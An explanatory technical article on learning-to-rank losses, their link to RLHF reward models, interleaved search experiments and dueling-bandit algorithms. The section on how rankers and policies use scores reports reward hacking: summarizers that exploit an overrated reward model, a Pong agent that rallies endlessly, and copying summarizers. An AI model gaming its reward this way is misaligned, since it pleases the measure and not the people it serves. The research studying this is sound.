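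The data came from a commercial search engine and covered 17,004 queries, with up to 1,000 documents per query and 569 features per document. Raters had graded some of the documents from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match), and Burges and colleagues formed pairs from documents with different grades, rather than using clicks or asking people to choose between two documents. Because raters had sometimes marked relevant documents as poor, the researchers added random ungraded documents as examples of low relevance. The training set had 384,314 documents and 3,464,289 pairs.

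They compared RankNet with four systems that learned from documents one at a time. They scored each system by NDCG, which gives credit for highly graded documents among the top 15 results, with more credit near the top, and equals 1 for a perfect order.

| System | NDCG on test queries |
|---|---|
| PRank, quadratic | 0.327 ± 0.011 |
| PRank, linear | 0.412 ± 0.010 |
| Averaged PRank | 0.454 ± 0.011 |
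| RankProp | 0.460 ± 0.010 |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 ± 0.010 |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 ± 0.010 |

All the scores are low partly because only about 1% of the test documents had grades, so a relevant but ungraded document near the top counted against a system. The one-layer RankNet is a weighted sum, like Ranking SVM, and it did better than the rival linear systems, which Burges and colleagues took as evidence for training on pairs. But its lead over RankProp is small, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The difference between the two versions of RankNet wasn't statistically significant. The test didn't include Ranking SVM, so it doesn't show whether the logistic loss works better than the margin.

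RankNet was the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that Microsoft shipped in its web search, according to *RankNet*, the company's retrospective on the project.

### Deriving the reward-model losses

With σ for the logistic function, the Bradley–Terry chance that one item beats another is σ(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*). If people make their choices independently, the probability of all the choices in a data set is the product of these chances, one for each comparison. The usual way to fit the model is to find the scores that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so the best scores minimize

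$$L = -\sum \log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$$

This is the model's negative log-likelihood. RankNet's loss reduces to the same expression when the label is hard, meaning that one item simply won. Setting P̄ to 1 gives

$$-o + \log(1 + e^{o}) = \log\frac{1 + e^{o}}{e^{o}} = \log(1 + e^{-o}) = -\log\sigma(o)$$

For their summaries, Stiennon and colleagues wrote the reward-model loss in this form from the start. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of summary *y* for post *x*, the loss is the average over all comparisons of

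$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{winner}}) - r(x, y_{\text{loser}})\big)$$

Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips, but their reward model scores each moment of a clip separately. The clip's score is the sum of the rewards over all its moments. With *A* and *B* as the two sums, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + e^{B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A - B)}} = \sigma(A - B)$$

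The cross-entropy for a hard label is then −log σ(*A* − *B*), which is again the Bradley–Terry expression. Because the rewards are summed over each clip, a choice between clips pushes up the reward for every moment of the preferred clip by the same amount and pushes down the reward for every moment of the other. The person didn't say which moment mattered, so the reward model can learn this only from many comparisons between different clips.

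RankNet handles a tie by setting the target to ½, which gives the same loss as the 2017 rule for two clips that a person calls equally good. This loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version for more than two options. Their labellers picked the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The predicted chance of choosing text *b* was

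$$\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

With two texts instead of four, this becomes σ of the difference, as before.

The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item a separate score, which provides no information about items outside the data. All of these rankers and reward models instead compute the score from the item's content, so they can also score a document or summary that nobody has compared with anything.

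### The loss for one pair

Suppose a model gives one summary a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) = 0.313 if the labeller preferred the first summary and log(1 + e) = 1.313 if the labeller preferred the second. RankNet would give the same losses for two documents with these scores, as would the basic 2017 formula for two clips whose rewards add up to 2 and 1, respectively.

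The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues ran differed slightly in assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even an obvious comparison leaves some chance of a mistake. This changes the predicted chance from *P̂* to 0.9*P̂* + 0.05. The next table compares the losses and includes Ranking SVM's slack for contrast.

| Lead of the preferred item | Ranking SVM slack | RankNet and 2020 reward model | 2017 reward model with random answers |
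|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| −3 | 4 | 3.049 | 2.379 |
| −6 | 7 | 6.002 | 2.952 |

Ranking SVM's loss for a pair is zero once the preferred item's score leads by 1, while the logistic loss keeps falling as the lead grows. When the wrong item leads by a lot, both losses grow roughly in proportion to the gap. The 2017 loss levels off at about 3.0, which limits the harm a single careless answer can do.

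### Different features and different uses

The formulas are close, but the systems around them aren't.

| | What computes the score | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | A weighted sum of hand-made features | Sorting links from five search engines |
| RankNet | A small neural network on 569 features | Sorting up to 1,000 documents |
| 2017 reward model | Deep networks that see what the system sees and does | Training robots and game players |
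| 2020 reward model | A pretrained language model | Training a model that writes summaries |

Joachims and the Microsoft researchers chose the features their rankers used, such as the length of a web address or the words in a title. Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model already trained on a large body of text and on human summaries, and added one layer that turns its internal representation into a single number. That layer computes a weighted sum of features, as Ranking SVM does, but the features come from the language model. The reward model could therefore detect differences that would be hard to write down as features. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

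The systems differ more in how they use the score. A search engine uses only the order, so doubling every score changes nothing. In RLHF, the policy is trained to maximize the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their direction. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. This is one reason to fix the scale, and Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's texts.

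A ranker also sorts documents that already exist. If it overrates a certain kind of page, some of those pages rise too high, but the ranker doesn't produce more of them. (Website owners might, and Joachims wondered whether a user could distort the ranking by repeatedly clicking particular links.) A policy writes new text and learns from the reward model's scores, so it can learn to write more of whatever the reward model overrates.

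Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drift, and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first. With further training they got worse, although the reward model predicted that they were getting better, and eventually labellers tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower. It is therefore not enough for a reward model to predict people's choices well on ordinary summaries. On news articles, for example, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%), but it favoured longer summaries more than people did.

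The earlier experiments had similar problems. Christiano and colleagues found that if they collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked this, perhaps because some of them took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned choices that were based on a shortcut.

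In both experiments, collecting new comparisons during training helped. Labellers preferred the Reddit summarizer trained with new comparisons to one trained on a fixed set 71% of the time. Search engines also need new clicks because users and pages change, but a ranker doesn't search for inputs that it scores incorrectly.

### What the shared loss says about descent

RankNet and reward models use the same loss, but this doesn't show that reward models came from RankNet, because anyone who fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood arrives at that loss. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, also gives this loss when applied to differences between features.

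RankNet and Ranking SVM are similar methods that share a source, but neither came from the other. Joachims described his optimization problem as similar to a method that Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer had published in 2000. Burges and colleagues also followed that work in training on pairs, and they didn't cite Joachims's 2002 paper. They took the logistic function from research on neural networks. They cited Bradley and Terry but considered models of that kind too restrictive, because no set of strengths can make one item certain to beat a second and the second certain to beat a third. Their own network can't predict complete certainty either. It uses certainty only as a training target, so its predictions still have the Bradley–Terry form.

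An unusual detail shared by two methods would be better evidence of copying than a shared standard formula. The 10% allowance for random answers isn't in RankNet, and neither the 2017 reward model nor the 2020 one uses Ranking SVM's margin. These differences don't rule out influence, because researchers often change what they borrow. Authors' statements about their sources are more direct evidence. Stiennon and colleagues credit learning to rank for their approach to reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues credited Bradley and Terry for their formula, and wrote that their algorithm followed the basic approach of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's work on preference-based reinforcement learning. Ideas from search could have reached them through that work, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether they did.

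## Live search-engine experiments with interleaved results

Joachims's live test of Striver in 2001 was an early case of interleaving. Websites more commonly use an A/B test, which shows each version of a page to a different random group of users and compares how the groups behave. Interleaving instead combines the results of both rankers into a single list, which looks like an ordinary page of results, and shows it to every user. Position bias would favour whichever ranker supplied the top result, so a coin toss decides which one does.

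### Balanced interleaving

Joachims's original method, published in 2002 and 2003, is now known as balanced interleaving. It merges two rankings as follows.

1. Toss a coin to decide which ranker goes first for this search.
2. Take the top result from that ranker, then the top result from the other.
3. Continue down both rankings in turn, skipping any result already in the merged list.

Suppose an old ranker orders its results A, B, C, D and a new ranker orders its results B, E, A, F. A coin toss puts the old ranker first, so the combined list starts with A, followed by B from the new ranker. The old ranker's second result, B, is already in the list, so the new ranker's second result, E, comes next, and then the old ranker's third, C. A user shown four results sees A, B, E, C and clicks on B and E.

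To count the vote, the method takes the lowest result she clicked, E, and finds the ranker that placed it higher. The new ranker placed E second, so the method counts her clicks on each ranker's top two results. She clicked one of the old ranker's top two (A and B) and both of the new ranker's (B and E), so the new ranker wins this search 2 to 1.

This method can be biased when two rankings differ only by a shift or an insertion, as Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*. Suppose one ranker orders the results A, B, C, D, the other orders them B, C, D, A, and a user clicks on one result at random. A click on A counts for the first ranker, while a click on B, C or D counts for the second, which places each of them one position higher. Random clicks therefore favor the second ranker three-quarters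 of the time, although they contain no information about quality.

### Team-draft interleaving

*How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims, 2008) introduced an interleaving method that works like two captains picking players for a friendly match.

1. Toss a coin to decide which ranker picks first in this round.
2. That ranker adds its highest result not yet in the list, and the other ranker then does the same. The system records which ranker picked each result.
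3. Start a new round with a new toss, and go on until the page is full.
4. Give each click to the ranker that picked the result. The ranker with more clicks wins the search.

With the rankings from the first example, suppose the old ranker wins the first toss and the new ranker wins the second. The user sees the same page as before and clicks on the same two results.

| Position | Result | Picked by | Clicked |
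|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Old ranker | No |
| 2 | B | New ranker | Yes |
| 3 | E | New ranker | Yes |
| 4 | C | Old ranker | No |

The new ranker now wins 2 to 0. Balanced interleaving gave both rankers credit for B because both ranked it near the top, while team-draft interleaving gives credit only to the ranker that picked it.

Team-draft interleaving also removes the bias in the shifted-rankings example. The first ranker picks A and the second picks B. C is then the highest remaining result in both rankings, so a coin toss determines which ranker gets it, and the other takes D. A user who clicks at random therefore favours neither ranker.

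A single search is weak evidence, so experimenters count each ranker's wins over many searches. Suppose the new ranker wins 500 searches, the old one wins 400 and the rest are ties. A fair coin tossed 900 times would give a split at least this uneven only about once in a thousand trials, so the result is good evidence that users favour the new ranker.

### Deliberately bad rankers on the arXiv search engine

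To test whether usage data can identify the better of two rankers, researchers need a pair in which they already know which ranker is better. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims created such pairs by degrading the arXiv search engine's existing ranker.

They made two series of rankers, each starting with the original. In the first, the next ranker stopped giving extra weight to particular fields, such as the title, and the worst ranker also shuffled the top results. In the second, the next ranker swapped two of the top five results with two from further down, and the worst swapped four. The second series was a harder test because the damage was subtler. In each series, the original should beat both damaged versions and the less damaged version should beat the other, which gives three comparisons.

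The researchers first tried absolute measures, computed separately for each ranker from its users' behaviour. They predicted how each measure would change as the results got worse.

| Measure | Expected change with worse results |
|---|---|
| Share of queries with no click | Rises |
| Share of queries that the user rewords | Rises |
| Queries per session | Rises |
| Clicks per query | Falls |
| Reciprocal rank of the highest click | Falls |
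| Average reciprocal rank of all clicks | Falls |
| Time to the first click | Rises |
| Time to the last click | Falls |

The reciprocal rank of a click is 1 divided by its position, so a click on the first result scores 1 and a click on the fourth scores 0.25.

None of the eight measures reliably reflected the quality of the rankers at the sample sizes in the study. Several are hard to interpret even in principle. A user may click more because there are more good results, or because the first result she opened didn't help. If she doesn't click at all, she may have found nothing, or she may have read the answer in the abstract. The measures also changed for reasons unrelated to the ranker, as the original ranker ran in two months and its curves differed between them.

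Radlinski and colleagues then compared the rankers in pairs, using both balanced and team-draft interleaving. They borrowed paired tests from sensory analysis, the study of how people perceive things such as the taste of food. Both interleaving methods identified the better ranker accurately and consistently.

Absolute measures might still be useful on a site with far more visitors than arXiv, since larger samples reduce noise. The researchers also constructed the known order themselves. Shuffling the top results is unlikely to help anyone, but the experiment provides little evidence about rankers that differ in less obvious ways, where experts might disagree about which is better.

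### The validation on commercial search engines

Search companies have many more users than arXiv, and the two rankers they compare are usually both good. In *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation*, Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012) combined data from Microsoft's and Yahoo!'s search engines with data from arXiv. They compared the interleaved votes with experts' relevance grades for documents and with absolute measures of clicks.

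The votes broadly agreed with the experts about which ranker was better. Experts judge documents for other people's queries and may misjudge what those people wanted. Users know what they want, but they choose from a title and a snippet, and position affects their choice. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, neither weakness is likely to explain the agreement. Earlier work had found that NDCG, the score used to test RankNet, correlated more strongly with interleaving than the other usual measures computed from expert grades.

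Interleaving also needed less data, since absolute click measures took roughly ten to a hundred times as many queries to distinguish two rankers with the same confidence. For a company that tests many small changes, this difference can determine which ones it can test.

The basic team-draft rule counts all clicks equally, although a click on the top result may be mostly habit and a click further down more deliberate. Chapelle and colleagues also proposed several rules for weighting clicks differently, which can give a clearer result from the same traffic.

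### Why a merged list needs fewer users

The 2008 blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* gives Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims's main explanation, which is that interleaving gives searchers the easier task of expressing a relative preference between two rankers. Stiennon and colleagues later had labellers compare summaries for the same reason.

There is also a statistical reason. For each search *i*, let *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) be the outcome if the user sees the new ranker's results and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) the outcome if she sees the old ranker's. The outcome might be 1 if she books a room and 0 if she doesn't. The effect of the new ranker is the average difference over all *N* searches:

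$$\tau = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \big)$$

An A/B test never observes both outcomes for one person, so it estimates τ by subtracting one group's average from another's, and differences between people add noise. On a travel site, a visitor with fixed dates will probably book something whichever ranker she gets, and a visitor who is only daydreaming will book nothing. Neither visitor's behavior reveals much about the rankers, but the two can easily land in different groups. An interleaved test shows each person results from both rankers in the same search, and a visitor who books nothing doesn't count for either ranker.

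### Interleaving at Airbnb and Amazon

A/B tests are particularly difficult for Airbnb because its users typically travel only about twice a year and may search for days before booking, and because most improvements to a mature search engine are small. Each test takes weeks, according to Zhang and colleagues. Testing a ranker on old search logs takes an hour or two but isn't accurate, partly because the logs only cover listings that the previous ranker showed. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving as an intermediate step to select candidates for A/B tests, and by 2025 it had run over a hundred interleaved experiments.

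Its version of team-draft interleaving tosses the coin only once per search. Each round compares the two rankers' next available results. If the results differ, they form a "competitive pair" and both go into the list, in the order set by the toss. If they are the same, the result goes into the list once and belongs to neither ranker. If the control's order is *a, b, c, d, e*, the new ranker's order is *b, c, a, f, g*, and the control goes first, the list becomes *a, b, c, d, f*. The control gets *a* and *d*, the new ranker gets *b* and *f*, and *c* belongs to neither.

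Airbnb counts bookings instead of clicks. Because a listing may appear in several searches before someone books it, the system credits every appearance during the experiment. A user counts as preferring the ranker with more wins, and the result is the share of users who prefer the new ranker minus the share who prefer the control. The engineers can check each experiment for bias by applying the same calculation to quantities that should be equal for both rankers, such as how many listings each showed and how often each went first. In one experiment, the rankers differed by no more than 0.02% on these two measures.

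To see how sensitive the method was, the engineers tested a ranker that moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to give a conclusive result, while interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic. Overall, Zhang and colleagues estimate that interleaving needs about a fiftieth of the traffic that an A/B test needs for similar statistical power.

They also compared 29 interleaved experiments with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same ranker. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their effect sizes had a correlation of 0.6. With only 29 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 65% to 92%. Some of the disagreement may come from the A/B tests, which are noisy when effects are small. Even so, a company that relied on interleaving alone would sometimes launch the wrong ranker.

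Amazon's results are similar. In *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search*, Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022) kept Joachims's way of merging lists and corrected its bias by reweighting the credit for clicks. In ten experiments, they found a sixtyfold gain in sensitivity over A/B tests. Another Amazon paper, *Interleaved online testing in large scale systems*, covers 75 interleaved experiments in product search. The companies' own engineers reported all of these gains, which aren't directly comparable because the companies count different events and run different A/B tests.

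The method is also useful to sites with modest traffic. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (Türkmen and Hienert, 2026) describes its use at GESIS Search, a German search engine for social scientists. When someone opens the record of a data set or publication, the site recommends up to ten similar items. The experiment compared five systems for choosing these items, two at a time. Users preferred recommendations from systems that compare the meaning of texts over those from systems that match words or follow earlier visitors' click paths. But preferences varied with the type of item, so the system that wins overall may be the wrong choice for some parts of a site.

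### When the vote goes to the wrong ranker

Interleaving assumes that users would choose the same results from a merged list as from the original ones. This assumption failed at Airbnb for a ranker that ordered listings by how likely people were to book them, then rearranged some to serve a secondary objective without losing bookings. Bookings were unchanged in the A/B test, but the ranker did significantly worse than the control in the interleaved test. Users in the A/B test saw listings from only one of the two rankers. In the interleaved test, users saw both and chose the control's listings, which people were more likely to book.

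Rankers that aim for variety have the same problem. A good mix of ten results may lose its value when half of them give way to results from another ranker. For such cases, Airbnb built an alternative that it calls counterfactual evaluation. Each user sees the results of only one ranker, as in an A/B test, but the system also runs the other ranker in the background. When the user books a listing, the system checks where each ranker had placed it. A difference of up to two places counts as a tie. If the gap is larger, the ranker that placed the listing higher gains

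$$g = 1 - \gamma^{\,\text{gap} - 2}$$

With γ set to 0.9, a gap of five places is worth 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.27. The main measure that Airbnb built this way had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results and was about 15 times as fast as an A/B test, while this gain measure alone was about 100 times as fast. Its own weakness is that both rankers use data about the same user's recent behaviour, so a ranker that makes better use of this data can benefit from engagement that its rival's results produced.

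Team-draft interleaving can also go wrong when the two sets of results don't interact. *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2017) notes that neither the method nor its extension to many rankers has "fidelity", meaning that the vote doesn't always match the real difference in quality. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that the expected outcome of a team-draft vote differs from the true difference in click-through rate.

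An invented example with three results shows how large the error can be. Ranker 1 ranks them A, B, C, and ranker 2 ranks them B, C, A. Users always look at the first position, look at the second half the time and look at the third a quarter of the time. They click on A 20% of the times they see it, click on C 80% of the times they see it, and never click on B. On its own, ranker 1's list gets 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.40 clicks per search and ranker 2's gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45, so ranker 2 is better.

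In the interleaved test, ranker 1 first picks A and ranker 2 picks B. C is the next choice for both, so a coin toss decides which ranker gets credit for it. Ranker 2 therefore gets no advantage from having placed C higher, while ranker 1 gets credit for every click on A. Averaged over the four possible outcomes of the tosses, ranker 1 wins 22% of searches and ranker 2 wins 8.5%. The test favors the worse ranker, and collecting more data would only make that wrong result look more certain.

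Zhang and colleagues reply that they have seen no trouble from such cases in production. They argue that a shift of one place hardly matters, so it should count as a tie. As evidence, they report that their counterfactual measures agreed better with A/B tests when they ignored gaps of up to two places than when they ignored only gaps of one. But the improvement was tiny (from 0.64 to 0.66 on one measure and from 0.58 to 0.60 on another) and was based on about 30 experiments. The flaw probably matters more for sites that often compare rankers differing mainly by small shifts near the top, where attention falls off fastest.

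### Which ranker, but not by how much

Even when the vote goes to the right ranker, it doesn't measure how much better that ranker is. A search counts as one win whether the better ranker was slightly more useful or saved the user an hour. A new ranker that wins 55% of the decided searches could be a little better for most users, or much better for some and a little worse for others. Airbnb's engineers mention a related difficulty with revenue, which varies continuously and is hard to convert meaningfully into wins and losses.

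Companies can partly get around this by running both kinds of test on the same rankers and learning how votes translate into A/B results. Bi and colleagues found high correlations between their estimates and the corresponding A/B measures at Amazon, and used these to express interleaved results in the units of an A/B test. The translation comes from past experiments on one site, so it may fail for a new kind of ranker. At Airbnb, where the correlation was 0.6, the interleaved results explained only about a third of the variation in the A/B results.

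Long-term effects are even harder to measure. Everyone in an interleaved test sees results from both rankers, so if a user comes back more often the next month, or stops coming, the experimenters can't attribute the change to either ranker. An A/B test can, if it keeps the same people in the same groups for long enough. Users also click on whatever looks best on the results page, so a ranker that favours misleading titles could keep winning clicks while users slowly lose confidence in the site. That loss would affect both rankers equally, because they share the same users.

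## Dueling-bandit theory when one option beats all others

An interleaved test compares only two rankers at a time, so a company with ten rankers has 45 possible pairs to test. Dueling-bandit theory is about how to choose the next pair while keeping regret low. Most of it assumes a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time.

### The K-armed problem

In 2009, Yue and colleagues defined the problem for a fixed number of arms, *K*, and *T* rounds of duels. The learner may duel an arm with itself. Each duel is independent of the others, and the chance that one arm beats another never changes. These chances form a table called the preference matrix, which is unknown to the learner at the start.

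*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) includes a preference matrix for real users, estimated from interleaved tests of six rankers on the arXiv search engine. Each number is the percentage of duels that the ranker on the left wins.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 55 | 54 | 61 | 61 |
| B | | 55 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| C | | | 54 | 51 | 56 |
| D | | | | 54 | 50 |
| E | | | | | 51 |

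Ranker A beats all the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. The gap between two arms is the amount by which the chance of winning exceeds one half:

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i \text{ beats } j) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A has a gap of 0.05 over B and 0.11 over E.

### Regret for a single duel

Suppose the learner compares two arms that the best arm would beat with probability 0.6 and 0.7. The best arm's gaps over them are 0.1 and 0.2. Yue and colleagues add the gaps, so the regret for this duel is 0.3. Yue and Joachims take the average in their 2011 paper, which gives 0.15. Both conventions are common, and a bound in one differs from the same bound in the other by a factor of two. Over *T* rounds, the summed version is

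$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \Delta_{*,a_t} + \Delta_{*,b_t} \big)$$

where * is the best arm, and *a<sub>t</sub>* and *b<sub>t</sub>* are the arms in round *t*.

Yue and colleagues call this strong regret. Their weak regret counts only the gap for the better of the two chosen arms, which is 0.1 in the example. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) instead uses "strong regret" for the larger of the two gaps, which is 0.2 here.

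Strong regret is zero only when the best arm duels itself, which for a search engine means showing the best ranker's own list. The learner learns nothing from that duel, because a coin toss decides the winner. Weak regret is zero whenever the best arm is one of the two, so the learner can keep testing other arms against it without adding regret. Sui and colleagues describe an algorithm by Chen and Frazier whose expected weak regret stays below a limit that depends on the number of arms but not on how long it runs. No algorithm can do this for strong regret. Strong regret suits interleaved search better, since the user gets results from both rankers, while weak regret suits a user who takes the better option and ignores the other.

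### Strong transitivity and the triangle inequality

Yue and colleagues assumed that the arms have an order from best to worst, in which each arm beats every arm below it more than half the time. They also made two assumptions about the sizes of the gaps. For any three arms where *i* is better than *j* and *j* is better than *k*, strong stochastic transitivity requires

$$\Delta_{ik} \ge \max(\Delta_{ij}, \Delta_{jk})$$

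and the stochastic triangle inequality requires

$$\Delta_{ik} \le \Delta_{ij} + \Delta_{jk}$$

Suppose users prefer A to B 55% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Transitivity then implies that they prefer A to C at least 60% of the time, and the triangle inequality implies at most 65%. The Bradley–Terry model, which satisfies both assumptions, predicts 64.7%.

Transitivity lets a learner draw conclusions about pairs it hasn't compared. The triangle inequality limits how much worse an arm can be than the best arm, given how it does against an arm ranked between them. Yue and colleagues use this limit to bound the regret from a duel even when neither arm is the best.

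### The least possible regret

The number of duels needed to tell which of two arms is better grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so a gap of 0.01 takes 25 times as many duels as a gap of 0.05.

Yue and colleagues used this to prove a lower bound on regret. They considered problems in which the better arm in every pair has the same gap, Δ. Any algorithm that does well on all such problems must use each inferior arm in at least about log *T* / Δ² duels. Each duel costs at least Δ, so each inferior arm costs about log *T* / Δ, and all of them together cost about

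$$\frac{K \log T}{\Delta}$$

This formula omits a constant factor, as do the other bounds below. It implies that regret can't stop growing, but regret can grow slowly. For example, log *T* only doubles when the number of rounds goes from a thousand to a million.

### Interleaved Filter

The algorithm that Yue and colleagues proposed, Interleaved Filter, first looks for the best arm and then uses it for all the remaining rounds.

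1. Pick a random arm as the candidate.
2. Duel the candidate with each remaining arm in turn, keeping a separate tally for each opponent.
3. Drop any arm that has clearly lost to the candidate.
4. If an arm has clearly beaten the candidate, drop the candidate and put that arm in its place. Also drop every arm that was behind the old candidate, even if only slightly, and clear the tallies.
5. Repeat until one arm is left.

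A result is clear once the observed share of wins differs from one half by more than a margin that shrinks with the number of duels, *n*:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(TK^2)}{n}}$$

With this margin, the chance of wrongly eliminating the best arm is at most 1/*T*. Even if that mistake causes regret in all *T* rounds, it adds only a constant to the expected total regret.

With the six arms in the arXiv matrix and 32,000 rounds, A needs roughly 1,150 duels to eliminate E or F, 5,600 to eliminate B or C, and 8,700 to eliminate D. Even if A happens to be the first candidate, finding the best arm takes about 22,000 of the 32,000 rounds. The summed regret would be about 1,160, compared with 3,840 for choosing both arms at random in every round.

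The "interleaved" in the algorithm's name refers to taking the opponents in turn, not to mixing search results. Taking turns matters because a knockout tournament, an obvious alternative, can have very high regret. If two bad arms are almost equal, the tournament has to keep comparing them until one wins clearly. In the slides *The Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue compares this to a soccer match that ends only when one team leads by three goals. Two equally bad teams could play for hours in front of an audience that would rather watch good ones. In Interleaved Filter, a bad candidate may also meet an arm of nearly the same quality, but it duels better arms at the same time, and all its matches end once one of them clearly beats it.

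Interleaved Filter's expected regret is at most on the order of *K* log *T* / Δ, where Δ is now the gap between the best arm and the second best. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The proof uses strong transitivity twice. First, it implies that a stronger arm is at least as likely as a weaker one to be the arm that defeats the candidate, so the candidates improve quickly and only about log *K* of them are needed. Second, it justifies dropping arms in step 4 that were only slightly behind the old candidate, because an arm that clearly beat that candidate is probably better than an arm that was losing to it. Without this extra elimination, the bound has another factor of log *K*.

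### Beat the Mean

Strong transitivity doesn't hold for the arXiv rankers. A beats B 55% of the time and B beats D 56% of the time, so under strong transitivity A would beat D at least 56% of the time. A actually beats D only 54% of the time.

Interleaved Filter can do badly in such cases. If each arm loses most heavily to the one just above it, successive candidates may improve by only one place in the ranking at a time. The algorithm then goes through about *K* candidates instead of about log *K*, and regret grows with *K*².

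Yue and Joachims therefore relaxed the assumption in 2011. They required it only for sets of three that include the best arm, and allowed violations up to a factor γ:

$$\gamma \, \Delta_{1k} \ge \max(\Delta_{1j}, \Delta_{jk})$$

Arm 1 is the best arm here. Strong transitivity corresponds to γ = 1. For the arXiv rankers, γ must be 1.5, because A's gap over D is 0.04 and B's is 0.06.

Their algorithm, Beat the Mean, works without a candidate. In each round, it compares the arm with the fewest recorded duels to an arm chosen at random from those still in play. Over many rounds, an arm's share of wins shows how it does against the average opponent. When the arm with the lowest share is clearly behind the arm with the highest, the algorithm drops the lower arm and deletes all duels against it from the other arms' records. The remaining records then show how each arm does against the average remaining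 arm.

The best arm doesn't always have the highest average win rate, since another arm may lose to it narrowly but beat the weaker arms by more. The method still works because it eliminates only the arm with the lowest average. The best arm beats every opponent more than half the time, so its average is above one half and can't be the lowest.

Beat the Mean's regret is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^7 K \log T}{\Delta}$$

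with high probability. When γ is 1, this is the same as Interleaved Filter's bound, but it is a stronger guarantee because it applies to nearly every run and not just to the average. When γ is 1.5, γ<sup>7</sup> is already 17. The algorithm also needs to know γ in advance, and uses it to widen its margins. At 1.5, the margin is 6.75 times as wide as for Interleaved Filter, so a clear result takes about 45 times as many duels. Yue and Joachims suggested that narrower margins might work in practice.

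They compared the two algorithms in simulations with up to 500 arms and ten billion rounds. When strong transitivity held, both algorithms' regret grew in proportion to the number of arms, but Interleaved Filter's varied much more from run to run because it depended on the first candidate. At γ = 1.3, Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than the number of arms, while Beat the Mean's still grew in proportion.

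### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Both algorithms need to know the number of rounds in advance. If the number they are given is too high, they explore for longer than necessary, and if it is too low, they may run out of rounds before finding the best arm. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) removed this requirement. It also dropped the assumptions about transitivity and the triangle inequality, assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists.

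Their algorithm, RUCB, gives each arm the benefit of the doubt. For every pair, it adds a bonus to the observed share of wins. If *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times arm *i* has beaten arm *j* and *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of duels between them, the optimistic estimate after *t* rounds is

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

where α is a constant greater than one half. Each round has three steps.

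1. Make a pool of the arms whose optimistic estimates are at least one half against every opponent. These arms could still be the Condorcet winner. Pick one of them as the champion, or any arm if the pool is empty.
2. Pick the arm with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion as the challenger. The champion's estimate against itself is always one half.
3. Duel the two and update the record.

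Suppose α is 0.51 and, after 1,000 rounds, B has won 45 of 100 duels against A. B's optimistic estimate is 0.45 + 0.19 = 0.64, so B stays in the pool. If B has won 900 of 2,000 duels against A after 10,000 rounds, the bonus is only 0.048 and the estimate falls just below one half, so B leaves the pool. If the two then stop dueling, the bonus slowly grows with ln *t* and B eventually returns. An unlucky early run therefore can't permanently eliminate the best arm.

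In step 2, the optimism favours the challengers over the champion. An arm duels itself only when no other arm has an optimistic estimate above one half against it. According to Sui and colleagues, this makes RUCB too cautious in practice, since it keeps testing other arms long after finding the best one.

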